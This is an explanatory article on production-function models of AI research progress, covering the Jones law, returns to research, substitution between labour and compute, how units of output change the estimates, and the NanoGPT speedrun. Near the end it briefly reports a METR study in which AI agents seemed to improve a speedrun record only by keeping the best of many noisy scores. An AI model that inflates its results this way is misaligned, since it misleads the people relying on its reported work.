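# Choosing the output measure in production-function models of AI research

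## What a research production function measures

A production function is an equation that relates the quantity of a product to the quantities of the inputs used to make it. A production function for wheat, for example, might relate tonnes of wheat to land, labour and fertiliser. Growth economists write similar equations for research, with scientists and equipment as the inputs and new knowledge as the product. In the 2020s, economists and forecasters began to apply them to AI research, where the inputs are researchers and compute (the processing that computer chips do) and the product is progress in AI. People use these models mainly to forecast progress, such as how much it would slow if the supply of chips stopped growing, or whether it would keep accelerating if AI systems took over the research.

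Progress in AI has no natural unit, unlike wheat, which is measured in tonnes. Every modeller therefore has to choose a quantity to represent progress, and the forecast depends partly on that choice.

### The Jones law of motion

Most of these models descend from an equation in Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). In many growth models of the time, a larger research workforce brought permanently faster growth. Jones argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted this, and he changed the equation so that steady growth needs a research effort that itself keeps growing. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion and write it as

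(growth rate of A) = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Here A is the output variable, which represents progress, and I is the research input, the effort that produces it. The constant θ sets the overall speed of progress.

The exponents λ and β describe elasticities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output that follows a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. The parallel-effort exponent λ is the elasticity of the rate of progress with respect to research effort at a given moment. It falls below 1 when people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The idea-difficulty exponent β measures how fast further proportional progress gets harder as A rises. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) compares research under such conditions to fishing in a pond with a limited stock, where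 each catch makes the next one harder.

Suppose, for example, that λ is 0.5 and β is 1, and that 100 researchers improve A at a rate of 20% a year. Doubling the team to 200 raises the rate by a factor of √2, to about 28%. If the team stays at 200 until A has doubled, the rate halves, to about 14%. Returning to 20% then takes 400 researchers, so the team has to double twice to offset one doubling of A.

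Papers differ in how they write the exponent on A, which causes some confusion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) puts the absolute amount that research adds to A per unit of time on the left-hand side, rather than the growth rate, and gives A the exponent φ on the right. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate and turns the exponent into φ − 1, so β = 1 − φ. If φ is 0.5, β is also 0.5. Each researcher then adds more to A in absolute terms as A rises, but the growth rate still falls unless effort increases. When economists say that ideas are getting harder to find, they are talking about the growth rate. The best-known study of the subject, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), reports that each doubling of the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in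 the early 1970s.

### Returns to research

In the example, two doublings of effort bought one doubling of A. That exchange rate is the returns to research, r = λ/β, here 0.5. It follows from the law in a few steps. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(growth rate of A) = log θ − β · log A + λ · log I

Now let time pass. In steady growth A and I each grow at a constant rate, so the left-hand side does not change. Over a year log A rises by the growth rate of A, written g_A, and log I by the growth rate of I, written g_I. For the right-hand side to stay constant as well, the two changes have to cancel:

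β · g_A = λ · g_I, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

A modeller who believes that a field is in steady growth can estimate r without knowing λ or β, by dividing the growth rate of A by the growth rate of research input. Erdil and colleagues do this for the United States, where A is total factor productivity, the part of economic output that measured labour and capital leave unexplained. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 and research input by 5.15%, which puts r at about 0.27. When they fit the whole law to the same data, they get about 0.25, so the simpler method makes little difference here.

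Despite this agreement, the data provide little information about the separate values of λ and β. The two series rise together so closely (their correlation is 0.974) that 66 yearly observations are about as informative about those values as three independent ones would be. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, which would mean that research effort, as measured, has no influence on productivity. Estimating r from growth rates involves assuming that it does have an influence.

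The shortcut of dividing growth rates can be badly wrong when growth isn't steady. The same survey covers Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers log their tests publicly. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the shortcut gives an r of about 2.4. Fitting the law to the full history gives 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of 1, a value that forecasters consider important. Progress was uneven, with a large jump in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. The fitted value of λ was also low, at about 0.39, and the shortcut is least reliable when λ is low.

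### Combining researchers with compute

The law includes only one research input, but AI research needs at least two, because people have to devise experiments and chips have to run them. Some modellers still use only one. The main model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) has experimental compute as its only research input. It measures progress by the time horizon, a metric devised by the evaluation organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI model completes half the time. In this model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. If researchers are included as a second input whose growth does not slow, the growth of the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%, according to a rough calculation in an appendix.

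Whitfill and Wu combine compute K and labour L through a function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

I = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of compute. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other while output stays the same. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, so it is replaced there by its limit, the Cobb-Douglas function K^γ · L^(1−γ). With equal weights and compute held at 1, extra labour raises the research input from its starting value of 1 as follows.

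| σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 100 | Ceiling as labour grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 | none |

The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, matters little if labour doubles but a great deal if it grows a hundredfold, as people imagine it would with AI systems doing the research. This is because when σ is below 1, a fixed stock of compute puts a ceiling on the research input, however much labour is added.

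Nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu tried to infer it from how four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) shifted between staff and compute between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages. With raw compute as the input, they got 2.58, which implies that staff and compute are easy substitutes. When they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, they got −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments. Both estimates use 27 observations and assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio that comes from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe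 the findings as inconclusive.

Researchers can measure past growth in research input without knowing σ. Cunningham and colleagues show that if companies choose their inputs to minimise costs, the growth rate of the combined input equals the average of the growth rates of its parts, weighted by spending. For example, if a laboratory spends half its research budget on staff, which grows at 40% a year, and half on compute, which grows at 100%, its research input grows at 70% a year. This method does not predict what would happen if one input grew rapidly while the other stayed fixed.

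Treating labour as a single quantity is open to dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that it commits the modeller to the odd belief that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He prefers to split research into tasks, some of which no amount of AI labour can yet do.

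### Why r = 1 attracts attention

Suppose AI systems can do everything human researchers do and the stock of chips stays fixed. Whitfill and Wu let A be the quality of the algorithms, so that doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run. If labour substitutes easily for research compute, the research input eventually grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for I in the law makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A when λ exceeds β, that is, when r > 1. Each improvement then more than offsets the added difficulty of the next. This is why forecasters often treat r > 1 as the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with hardware fixed.

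The condition is stricter when compute is harder to replace. In the Cobb-Douglas case, only labour's share of the effect counts, so (1−γ) · λ must exceed β. With σ below 1, acceleration requires a negative β, meaning that proportional progress gets easier as A rises. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a human team of constant size would then produce an explosion without AI. The threshold can also be lower. Erdil and colleagues model an economy that reinvests its output in research, where growth can still explode with r somewhat below 1, and they caution that behaviour does not always change at r = 1.

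All of this assumes that a 1% rise in A supplies 1% more research effort, whatever A measures. That assumption is plausible if A is the number of AI researchers a chip can run, but it needs an argument if A is a test score.

### Output as an inferred quantity

Under the heading "The output measure might be unknown", Erdil and colleagues write that the law may hold for some A that nobody knows how to measure. This problem arises before any question of statistical technique. Most measures of efficiency are latent variables, which researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from other observations using a model. A different model gives a different history of A from the same observations, and therefore a different r, since r is roughly g_A divided by g_I.

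Estimates of China's total factor productivity show how much the choice of output measure can matter. Bosworth and Collins used China's official output figures and estimated that productivity grew by 3.6% a year between 1978 and 2004. Feenstra, Inklaar and Timmer used a series that gives China a higher output in 1978, and they estimated growth near zero. These two estimates imply different values of r, and counting Chinese researchers more accurately would not reconcile them.

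Even for the chess program Stockfish, whose games have definite results, efficiency has to be inferred. The results yield an Elo rating, which measures playing strength rather than efficiency. Erdil and colleagues converted ratings to efficiency using published measurements of how many rating points the program gains from extra computing time. On that scale, a gain of 100 points counts as roughly a doubling of A. The figure of 55% annual growth in efficiency depends on this conversion, and so do both estimates of r.

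Progress in AI research is harder to measure than progress in chess. Erdil and colleagues give two reasons why a single number describes software efficiency poorly. An innovation may save a larger proportion of compute in big applications than in small ones, and progress may be quick on a narrow benchmark (a standard set of test problems) but barely noticeable on a broader one. The methods they review either track the resources needed to pass a fixed threshold on one benchmark or fit a model that averages across many results. Erdil and colleagues consider both approaches imperfect but better than having no measure.

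Modellers of AI progress choose among four broad families of measure. The first is loss at fixed compute, which measures how far a model's prediction error falls when a newer method uses the same compute as an older one. The second is compute saved at fixed performance, which measures how much less compute the newer method needs to match the older result. Cunningham and colleagues define A this way, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The third is the capability of finished models, using measures such as single benchmark scores, METR's time horizon and composites like the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The fourth is a count of innovations, papers or patents, which is closest to the fuller model in Jones's 2004 chapter, where A is the number of kinds of capital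 goods invented so far.

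## How a change of units changes the fitted parameters

Some output measures are nearly the same quantity in different units. Scaling laws, which are equations fitted to the results of many training runs, describe reducible loss as a power of training compute. Reducible loss is the part of a model's prediction error that more compute can remove. Cunningham and colleagues treat the Epoch Capabilities Index as roughly linear in the logarithm of compute. If such relations held exactly, two modellers could agree on every fact about the same laboratories over the same years and still report different values of β and r, because one measured progress in loss and the other in compute.

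Multiplying the scale by a constant leaves every growth rate unchanged. If compute is counted in thousands of operations rather than single operations, for example, the constant θ in the Jones law absorbs the difference. Other parameters change when the new scale is a power or a logarithm of the old one.

### Raising the output to a power

Suppose one modeller measures progress by A and another by B = A^κ, where κ is a positive constant. If κ is 2, for example, B quadruples whenever A doubles. The law for B follows from the law for A:

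1. B grows κ times as fast as A, so g_B = κ · g_A.
2. Substituting the Jones law for g_A gives g_B = κ · θ · A^(−β) · I^λ.
3. Since A = B^(1/κ), this becomes g_B = κθ · B^(−β/κ) · I^λ.

The result is another Jones law, in which the difficulty exponent β becomes β/κ and r = λ/β therefore becomes κr. The parallel-effort exponent λ does not change, because it describes the effect of different amounts of effort at a single moment, when both modellers are looking at the same state of the technology. β changes because it is a rate per 1% of progress, and the two modellers disagree about how much progress counts as 1%.

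The Stockfish estimate shows how much the fitted parameters can depend on κ. Erdil and colleagues converted Stockfish's ratings to efficiency with the formula exp(ΔE/142.987), where ΔE is the gain in rating points, so a gain of about 100 points counts as a doubling of efficiency. Suppose a doubling of computing time had been worth only 50 points. The constant would then be half as large and every efficiency factor would be squared, which is a power change with κ = 2. With the same games, ratings and number of tests, the fitted β would fall from 0.476 to 0.238, and r would rise from 0.825 to 1.65, moving from below 1 to above it.

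Because A has no natural unit, as Tadepalli notes, data can fix β only relative to the other elasticities that refer to it. One quantity does stay the same under a power change, and it comes from integrating the law between two dates:

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ · ∫ I^λ dt

The right-hand side adds up research effort over time, adjusted for duplication, so A^β increases linearly with cumulative research. A modeller who uses B computes B^(β/κ), which equals A^β. Tadepalli uses this to express acceleration per 1% of cumulative research instead of per 1% of A, so the result doesn't depend on the units of A.

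λ has a similar problem on the input side. Replacing I by I² would halve λ and r without any change in the facts. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by convention: they define research effort so that doubling every input doubles it.

### Taking the logarithm

Many scores behave like the logarithm of an efficiency measure. Let S = ln A. If A grows by a constant percentage each year, S rises by a constant amount, so steady exponential growth of A is a straight line in S. Substituting into the Jones law gives the speed at which S rises:

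dS/dt = g_A = θ · e^(−βS) · I^λ

Dividing by S gives its growth rate:

g_S = θ · S^(−1) · e^(−βS) · I^λ

This is no longer a Jones law, because e^(−βS) is not a power of S. A modeller who fits one anyway will get a difficulty exponent that depends on the range of S in the data. The local exponent, which is the percentage fall in g_S that follows a 1% rise in S with effort fixed, equals 1 + βS. The βS term reflects real difficulty, since a 1% rise in S means a rise of about S% in A, and each 1% rise in A lowers A's growth rate by about β%. The 1 arises only because a step of fixed size is a smaller proportion of a larger S. If β were zero, constant effort would keep A growing at the same rate, but someone who measured progress by g_S would still conclude that it was getting harder.

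S is zero where A equals 1, so the exponent also depends strongly on the unit chosen for A, a choice that was harmless before. Suppose β = 0.32 and A is effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by the factor by which better algorithms have reduced the compute needed. If A is 10²⁵ when measured in single operations, S is 57.6 and the local difficulty exponent is about 19. If the modeller instead measures the same A in units of 10²⁴ operations, S is 2.3 and the exponent is about 1.7.

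An index can also scale and shift the logarithm, so that S = a + b · ln A. The local exponent is then 1 + βS/b. The scale factor b cancels out because it also scales S, but the offset a still changes the exponent.

### Why the elasticity of substitution survives

The elasticity of substitution σ describes which combinations of staff and compute give equal output. Suppose that, from the same starting A, 100 researchers with 10 units of compute would advance A exactly as far as 50 researchers with 30 units. Both teams would finish at the same A, so they would also finish at the same A², the same ln A, and the same value of any other increasing transformation of A.

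The calculus agrees. Call the output Q. The rate at which compute can replace labour without changing Q is the ratio of their marginal products, the extra output from a little more of each. If a modeller replaces Q by h(Q), where h is increasing, both marginal products pick up the same factor h′(Q), which cancels:

[h′(Q) · ∂Q/∂L] / [h′(Q) · ∂Q/∂K] = (∂Q/∂L) / (∂Q/∂K)

σ is the percentage change in the ratio of compute to labour that goes with a 1% change in this rate, with output held fixed. Since neither the rate nor the combinations that count as equal have changed, σ has not changed either.

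Two output measures can imply different values of σ only if they rank progress differently. Suppose the larger team works on training data for practical tasks while the smaller one runs many big experiments. If the two teams tie on loss but the larger one scores higher on a benchmark of practical tasks, the combinations of inputs that give equal output differ between the measures. No change of units can remove this difference, because the measures rank the teams differently.

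This makes σ less sensitive to the choice of output than β or r. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from companies' responses to prices, so they didn't need a measure of progress, though their two estimates conflict. Their method assumes that companies minimise the cost of producing something, so it estimates σ for whatever output the companies were pursuing.

### One imaginary history in several units

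In a made-up example, research input doubles over one year, effective compute triples, a capability index rises from 150 to 165, and the time horizon doubles three times. Reducible loss falls as the 0.05 power of effective compute, so its inverse rises by about 5.6% (3^0.05 ≈ 1.056).

Because input doubles exactly once, the shortcut estimate of r is the number of times output doubles in the year. The last column gives the difficulty exponent each measure implies if λ is 0.5 and the index is linear in the logarithm of effective compute.

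| Output variable | Change over the year | r from growth rates | β if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | × 3 | 1.58 | 0.32 |
| Inverse of reducible loss | × 1.056 | 0.08 | 6.3 |
| Capability index | 150 to 165 | 0.14 | 4.5 at the start |
| Same index, zero moved up by 100 points | 50 to 65 | 0.38 | 2.2 at the start |
| Time horizon | × 8 | 3.0 | 0.17 |

The estimates of r differ by a factor of nearly 40, even though they describe the same events. In this history, effective compute, the inverse of loss and the time horizon are powers of one another, so their values of r are in the same ratio as their growth rates. Dividing λ by β reproduces each value of r.

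For the two versions of the index, the shortcut doesn't match the result of dividing the parameters. Dividing 0.5 by 4.5 gives 0.11, while the shortcut gives 0.14 on the original scale. Dividing 0.5 by 2.2 gives 0.23, while the shortcut gives 0.38 on the shifted scale. They differ because the shortcut assumes steady growth, but an index that gains 15 points every year has a falling growth rate. If the next year repeats the first, with input doubling and effective compute tripling again, the index goes from 165 to 180 on the original scale. The shortcut then gives 0.13 on that scale and 0.30 on the shifted one. A modeller might report falling returns to research when only the index's distance from zero has changed.

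The invented growth rates are fairly close to those in real calibrations. In Tadepalli's baseline, research labour grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year, efficiency by 2.5 and the time horizon by 6.9. Real estimates of r differ for many reasons besides units, but the choice of units alone could produce differences of this size.

### What counts as acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as a growth rate of A that is higher when A is higher, with outside inputs such as human labour held fixed. A power change preserves this property because g_B is always κ times g_A. A logarithm does not preserve it in general, because a rising growth rate of A makes the slope of S increase, but the growth rate of S rises only if that slope increases by a larger proportion than S does.

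Suppose the index in the imaginary history gains 16 points in its second year instead of 15, going from 165 to 181. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3.23 that year, up from 3 the year before, so its growth rate is rising. The index's percentage growth falls from 10% to 9.7%, even though a plot of the index bends upward.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives an example that can be solved exactly. Let A follow dA/dt = A · ln A. The growth rate of A is then ln A, which rises without limit. If we instead measure output as S = ln A, the equation becomes dS/dt = S, so S grows exponentially at a constant rate. If S starts at 1, A is about 2.7, 15, 1,618 and 530 million at times 0, 1, 2 and 3, while S multiplies by about 2.7 at each step.

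Ord wants to distinguish growth that is merely faster than exponential from growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. Models that make dA/dt a power of A cannot show the difference, because in them all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity. Under the equation above, A never does. Ord finds the date by integrating 1/f(A), where dA/dt = f(A), which adds up the time needed for each small gain in A. Relabelling the gains does not change how long they take, so the date is the same for A, A², ln A and any other increasing scale without a ceiling. This definition of an explosion therefore stays the same under most changes of unit, but it is hard to use. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, and supposes that the models stop matching reality before that date. People can observe only the path up to that point, and they still have to choose a unit to describe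 it.

Cunningham and colleagues allow that algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while capability does not. This can happen if capability responds less and less to efficiency, and their example is a hard ceiling on capability. A logarithmic scale has a similar effect without a ceiling, because the elasticity of ln A with respect to A is 1/ln A, which shrinks as A grows. They define capability as the exponential of the Epoch index, and since the index looks linear in log compute, they get a roughly constant elasticity of about 6.5. If they had used the index itself, the elasticity would have been 6.5 divided by the index, and would have fallen as the index rose.

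The effect on the test for accelerating capability, which requires a sum to exceed 1, would be small at present. With the index at 160, the correction to that sum would be about −0.04. Moving the zero up by 100 points would make it about −0.11. Cunningham and colleagues note that the strength of the feedback loop itself does not depend on this choice.

Comparisons between competitors have the same weakness. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) warns that the gap between the United States and China could grow on one metric and shrink on a closely related one. Suppose two laboratories follow the imaginary history, one always exactly a year behind the other. The follower starts with a time horizon of one hour and the leader with eight hours. A year later they are at eight and 64 hours, so the gap has widened from seven hours to 56. On the index, the gap is 15 points in both years. On reducible loss,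 scaled so that the follower starts at 1, the gap narrows from 0.053 to 0.051. To say whether the gap matters more than before, an analyst needs a view on what an extra hour, point or unit of loss is worth.

### A rule for choosing the form

Economists disagree about whether to measure growth in corn yields in bushels or percentages, a debate that Clancy, of the Institute for Progress, reviews in an essay for the OECD. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort in American agriculture stayed roughly constant, while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. As yields climbed from roughly 100 bushels per acre to 150, that annual gain fell from 1.5% of the yield to 1.0%. Bloom and colleagues would count the falling percentage as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. Their critics answer that constant effort kept producing constant gains in bushels.

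The Jones law can accommodate either reading. With constant effort, A^β rises in a straight line, so if A is the yield itself, the record implies β = 1. If A is the exponential of the yield, its growth rate is constant and β = 0. The economics site Equitable Growth raised this kind of doubt about an earlier version of the paper in a *Should-Read* note. It accepted the result on the paper's chosen scale but asked why that scale should be the benchmark. Clancy explains that the reason comes from growth theory, where the standard models link steady percentage growth in income per person to steady percentage growth in technology. That is a good reason to measure technology proportionally when the question is about income, but it is less clear what it implies for a test score.

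Erdil and colleagues offer a more general rule for deciding whether X, log X or exp X should serve as A, where X is some measure of efficiency. They advise choosing the form in which exponentially growing input should lead to exponentially growing output, perhaps after a period of adjustment.

The rule comes from the law itself. Let I grow at a constant rate g_I from a starting value I₀, and let A start at A₀. The integrated law becomes

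A^β = A₀^β + (βθ · I₀^λ / (λ · g_I)) · (e^(λ · g_I · t) − 1)

The exponential term eventually becomes much larger than the constants. A^β then grows at the rate λ · g_I, so A grows at (λ/β) · g_I, which is r · g_I. If β and λ are positive, A therefore always ends up growing exponentially when the input does. An output measure that behaves differently in the long run is the wrong choice for A.

Under the rule, the output measure for chess is the exponential of the rating, which Erdil and colleagues used. If the imaginary history continued unchanged, the raw index, which climbs in a straight line while input keeps doubling, would fail the rule, and its exponential would pass. This excludes the estimates of 0.14 and 0.38, which drift from year to year and depend on where the index's zero is set. Shifting the index by 100 points only multiplies its exponential by a constant, which changes θ and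 no other fitted parameter.

Whether the rule settles the choice of form or assumes the answer depends on how the modeller applies it. Erdil and colleagues word it in terms of what "we think" growing input should do, and applying it that way assumes that β is positive. If β were zero, exponentially growing effort would make the growth rate of A itself grow exponentially, and a modeller following the rule would reject that A. In the corn example, a modeller who expects exponentially growing research to produce exponentially growing yields will choose the yield as A and find β = 1. The data from 1980 to 2008 cannot support that expectation, because effort hardly changed, so the finding that ideas get harder to find on that scale would come from the modeller's expectation rather than the data.

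The rule is more informative when a modeller applies it to a record in which input grew exponentially. The data can then favour one of the three forms over the others, but they can't show that the law is right, since some increasing transformation will turn any steadily rising series into an exponential. If both series are exactly exponential, a regression can recover r but can't recover λ or β at all, which is an extreme case of the problem with the American productivity data. Records that fit the rule best therefore provide the weakest test of the law. Testing it requires periods or fields in which input grew at different rates. If the form is right, output growth should settle at the same multiple of input growth in each of them.

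The adjustment to exponential growth can also be slow. In the integrated law, the weight of the starting conditions relative to the exponential term halves every ln 2/(λ · g_I) years. In the imaginary history, with λ at 0.5 and input doubling yearly, that takes two years. With Stockfish's fitted λ of 0.39 and input growth of 23% a year, it takes roughly eight, and the record runs only from 2013 to 2024. A form could be correct and still not look exponential over such a period.

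Growth can also look exponential over a short record without being exponential. METR reads its time-horizon series as exponential growth since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the same series and found that its inflection point had already passed. METR has since measured much longer horizons, which counts against a past inflection point but doesn't rule out a future one. If growth did level off while research input kept growing exponentially, neither the time horizon nor its logarithm would satisfy the rule.

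A modeller who fully accepts the rule still has to choose a power of A, because if A eventually grows exponentially, so does A^κ for every positive κ. In the imaginary history, effective compute (r = 1.58), the inverse of reducible loss (r = 0.08) and the time horizon (r = 3.0) all satisfy the rule. So do the exponential of the index (r of about 22) and the exponential of one-tenth of the index (r of about 2.2), and no record of inputs and outputs could favour one of these two exponentials over the other. Comparing r with 1 is therefore meaningless until the modeller has specified how much extra research effort a 1% rise in the chosen A supplies.

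## Loss at a fixed amount of compute

Reducible loss was one of the candidates for A in the imaginary history. It is a natural choice in one respect, since developers train language models by lowering their loss. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.28, for example, means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−3.28), or about 1 in 27.

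### Converting loss into compute

The simplest scaling law for loss is

L = E + k · C^(−a)

where C is training compute and k and a are constants. The floor E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The reducible loss is L − E. Cunningham and colleagues name a law of this family, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 and which people call Chinchilla, as still the basic model of how data and compute determine loss.

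Epoch AI describes progress in software as a shift of such a curve. Plot loss against compute for an old method and a new one. The vertical gap between the curves is the loss saved at fixed compute, and the horizontal gap is the compute saved at fixed loss. If the new method makes each unit of compute do the work of G units, the vertical gap gives G in three steps:

1. With compute C, the old method reaches L_old = E + k · C^(−a).
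2. With the same compute, the new method reaches L_new = E + k · (G·C)^(−a).
3. Subtracting E from both and dividing gives (L_old − E)/(L_new − E) = G^a, so G = [(L_old − E)/(L_new − E)]^(1/a).

This assumes that the new method leaves E and a unchanged. If it changes a, the gain varies with the scale of the run.

Suppose a new method lowers the loss from 2.90 to 2.85. The gain depends on values of E and a that the two losses alone can't supply:

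| | a = 0.05 | a = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| E = 1.9 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| E = 1.7 | 2.3 times | 1.3 times |

Small errors in the floor or the exponent therefore change the answer a great deal. The exponent also affects the returns to research. In the imaginary history, the r of 0.08 for inverse loss becomes about 1.6 in units of compute if a is 0.05, but only about 0.5 if a is 0.15.

The errors partly cancel if a researcher estimates E and a from the same set of training runs. For a small improvement, ln G is roughly the drop in loss divided by a · (L − E), the slope of the curve at that point. A researcher can estimate this slope well from runs with losses near 2.90, even when those runs can't separate the floor from the exponent. For example, a floor of 1.9 with an exponent of 0.05 has the same slope at a loss of 2.90 as a floor of 2.4 with an exponent of 0.10, so the estimated gains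 from a small improvement are similar, at 2.8 and 2.9. But if years of research lower the loss to 2.60, the estimated gains are about 1,250 and 9,500. The conversion is therefore safer for comparing a new method with its predecessor than for measuring a decade of progress.

A different problem with the unconverted vertical gap is that the same improvement reduces loss by less in a bigger run. With E at 1.9 and a at 0.05, a 2.8-fold gain lowers a loss of 2.90 by 0.05 but a loss of 2.40 by only 0.025. A modeller who recorded raw reductions in loss while laboratories scaled up would conclude that research was slowing down even if each new method brought the same proportional gain.

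Some contests score entries by loss at a fixed amount of compute. Q Labs runs one called Slowrun, which has a track that allows two hours on a single machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Another contest, whose rules appear in *Record submissions*, allows ten minutes of training on the same hardware and accepts a new record only if it lowers the loss by at least 0.005. On the first curve in the example, lowering the loss by that much would take about 10% more compute.

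### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun instead fixes the loss and times the training. This measures the horizontal gap directly, without requiring values for E or a. Contestants train a language model on eight H100s until its loss reaches 3.28 on a held-out part of FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The target matches the loss of AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Contestants may change almost anything except the stream of training text. Because results vary between runs, they must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target.

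The rows up to January 2025 in the table below come from the list of records in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024). The March 2026 time is the starting point METR (2026) used for an experiment with AI agents, published in July. The June time comes from a post by Wang (2026) about an entry by a group called Recursive SI.

| Date | Minutes | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's baseline |
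| June 2024 | 31.4 | Tuned learning rate, new encoding of word positions |
| October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new rule for updating the model's weights |
| October 2024 | 15.2 | Several changes to the architecture |
| November 2024 | 5.03 | Longer context, with a faster tool for computing attention |
| January 2025 | 2.93 | Smaller batches (record 21) |
| March 2026 | 1.43 | 57 further records |
| June 2026 | 1.29 | Recursive SI's entry |

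The total speedup is about 35-fold. It is an unusually clean measure of output, although the organisers changed the timing rules after record 21, which added about four seconds to that record. By early 2025 the contestants had cut the training text needed from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, a 14-fold reduction, while the time had fallen 15-fold, so most of the speedup to that point had come from learning more per token. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, used AI tools to estimate the arithmetic operations in each record. He concluded that the fall in operations explained nearly all of the fall in time, with other improvements adding a factor of only about 1.1.

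The growth rate is less clear than the total because it depends on the start date. Counted from May 2024, a 35-fold gain is more than fivefold a year. Gundlach treats the contest as a proxy for progress since GPT-2 and spreads a similar gain over 2019 to 2026, which gives about 1.6-fold a year. A good argument for the longer period is that most of the speedup came from existing work. In an April note, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from existing papers or software accounted for a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing work for 3.0-fold and ideas that originated in the speedrun for 1.6-fold. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records. Dividing the growth rate since May 2024 by the growth in contestants' effort would therefore credit them with years of other people's research.

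That effort is also hard to measure, since the list contains only successes. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes dozens of failed experiments behind a submission that saved 0.6 seconds. METR interviewed two prolific contributors for its July study, and their answers implied about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement. It also found, partly from a language model's estimates, that the effort per record had stayed fairly stable since January 2025, as had the average percentage gain. If accurate, these findings would put β near zero on this scale. METR had expected the effort to rise, so it found the stability somewhat surprising, and it calls the language model's estimates very speculative.

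Noise can also look like progress. When METR had AI agents try to improve the March 2026 record, two of the models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to succeed. Fresh runs of their final code showed no gain over the starting point. The agents had kept the best of many noisy scores, the error that the contest's significance rule guards against.

### The 700-fold figure

Cunningham and colleagues give a much larger number in a footnote. They suggest measuring A by the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss, and write that algorithmic progress cut this time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If faster chips contributed to that factor, it would overstate what research on algorithms achieved. Chips can make a large difference. An older copy of the speedrun's notes on ecosyste.ms lists the baseline run at 90 minutes on eight Nvidia A100s and 45 minutes on eight H100s, the next generation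 of chip.

The footnote gives no source and does not mention hardware. The figure probably comes from Parker Whitfill, one of the paper's co-authors. METR attributes to him an estimate of a 707-fold speedup "on fixed hardware". That would exclude faster chips, but the estimate does include better use of the chips, such as storing numbers with fewer digits and moving less data when computing the attention step.

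This does not match the paper's own definition of A, which is the inverse of training compute. According to METR, Whitfill and Gundlach agree that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Over seven years, that compounds to a factor of between 27 and 41. Whitfill's total therefore implies a further factor of roughly 20 from performing operations faster. Gundlach attributes a factor of only about 2.25 to such gains between 2019 and 2024, and METR gives his estimate of the total fall in cost as about 75-fold. He thinks the prices and training details behind his calculation could easily be off by a factor of four.

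A 700-fold gain over seven years is about 2.5-fold a year, while a 30-fold gain is about 1.6-fold. In logarithms, the faster rate is nearly double the slower one, so it would nearly double the shortcut estimate of r for the same research input. The two kinds of gain also differ in how long they can continue. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the low-level code that runs on chips is 50% efficient, it can improve only by another factor of two. Extending the 700-fold trend would therefore mean extrapolating some gains that are close to their limit.

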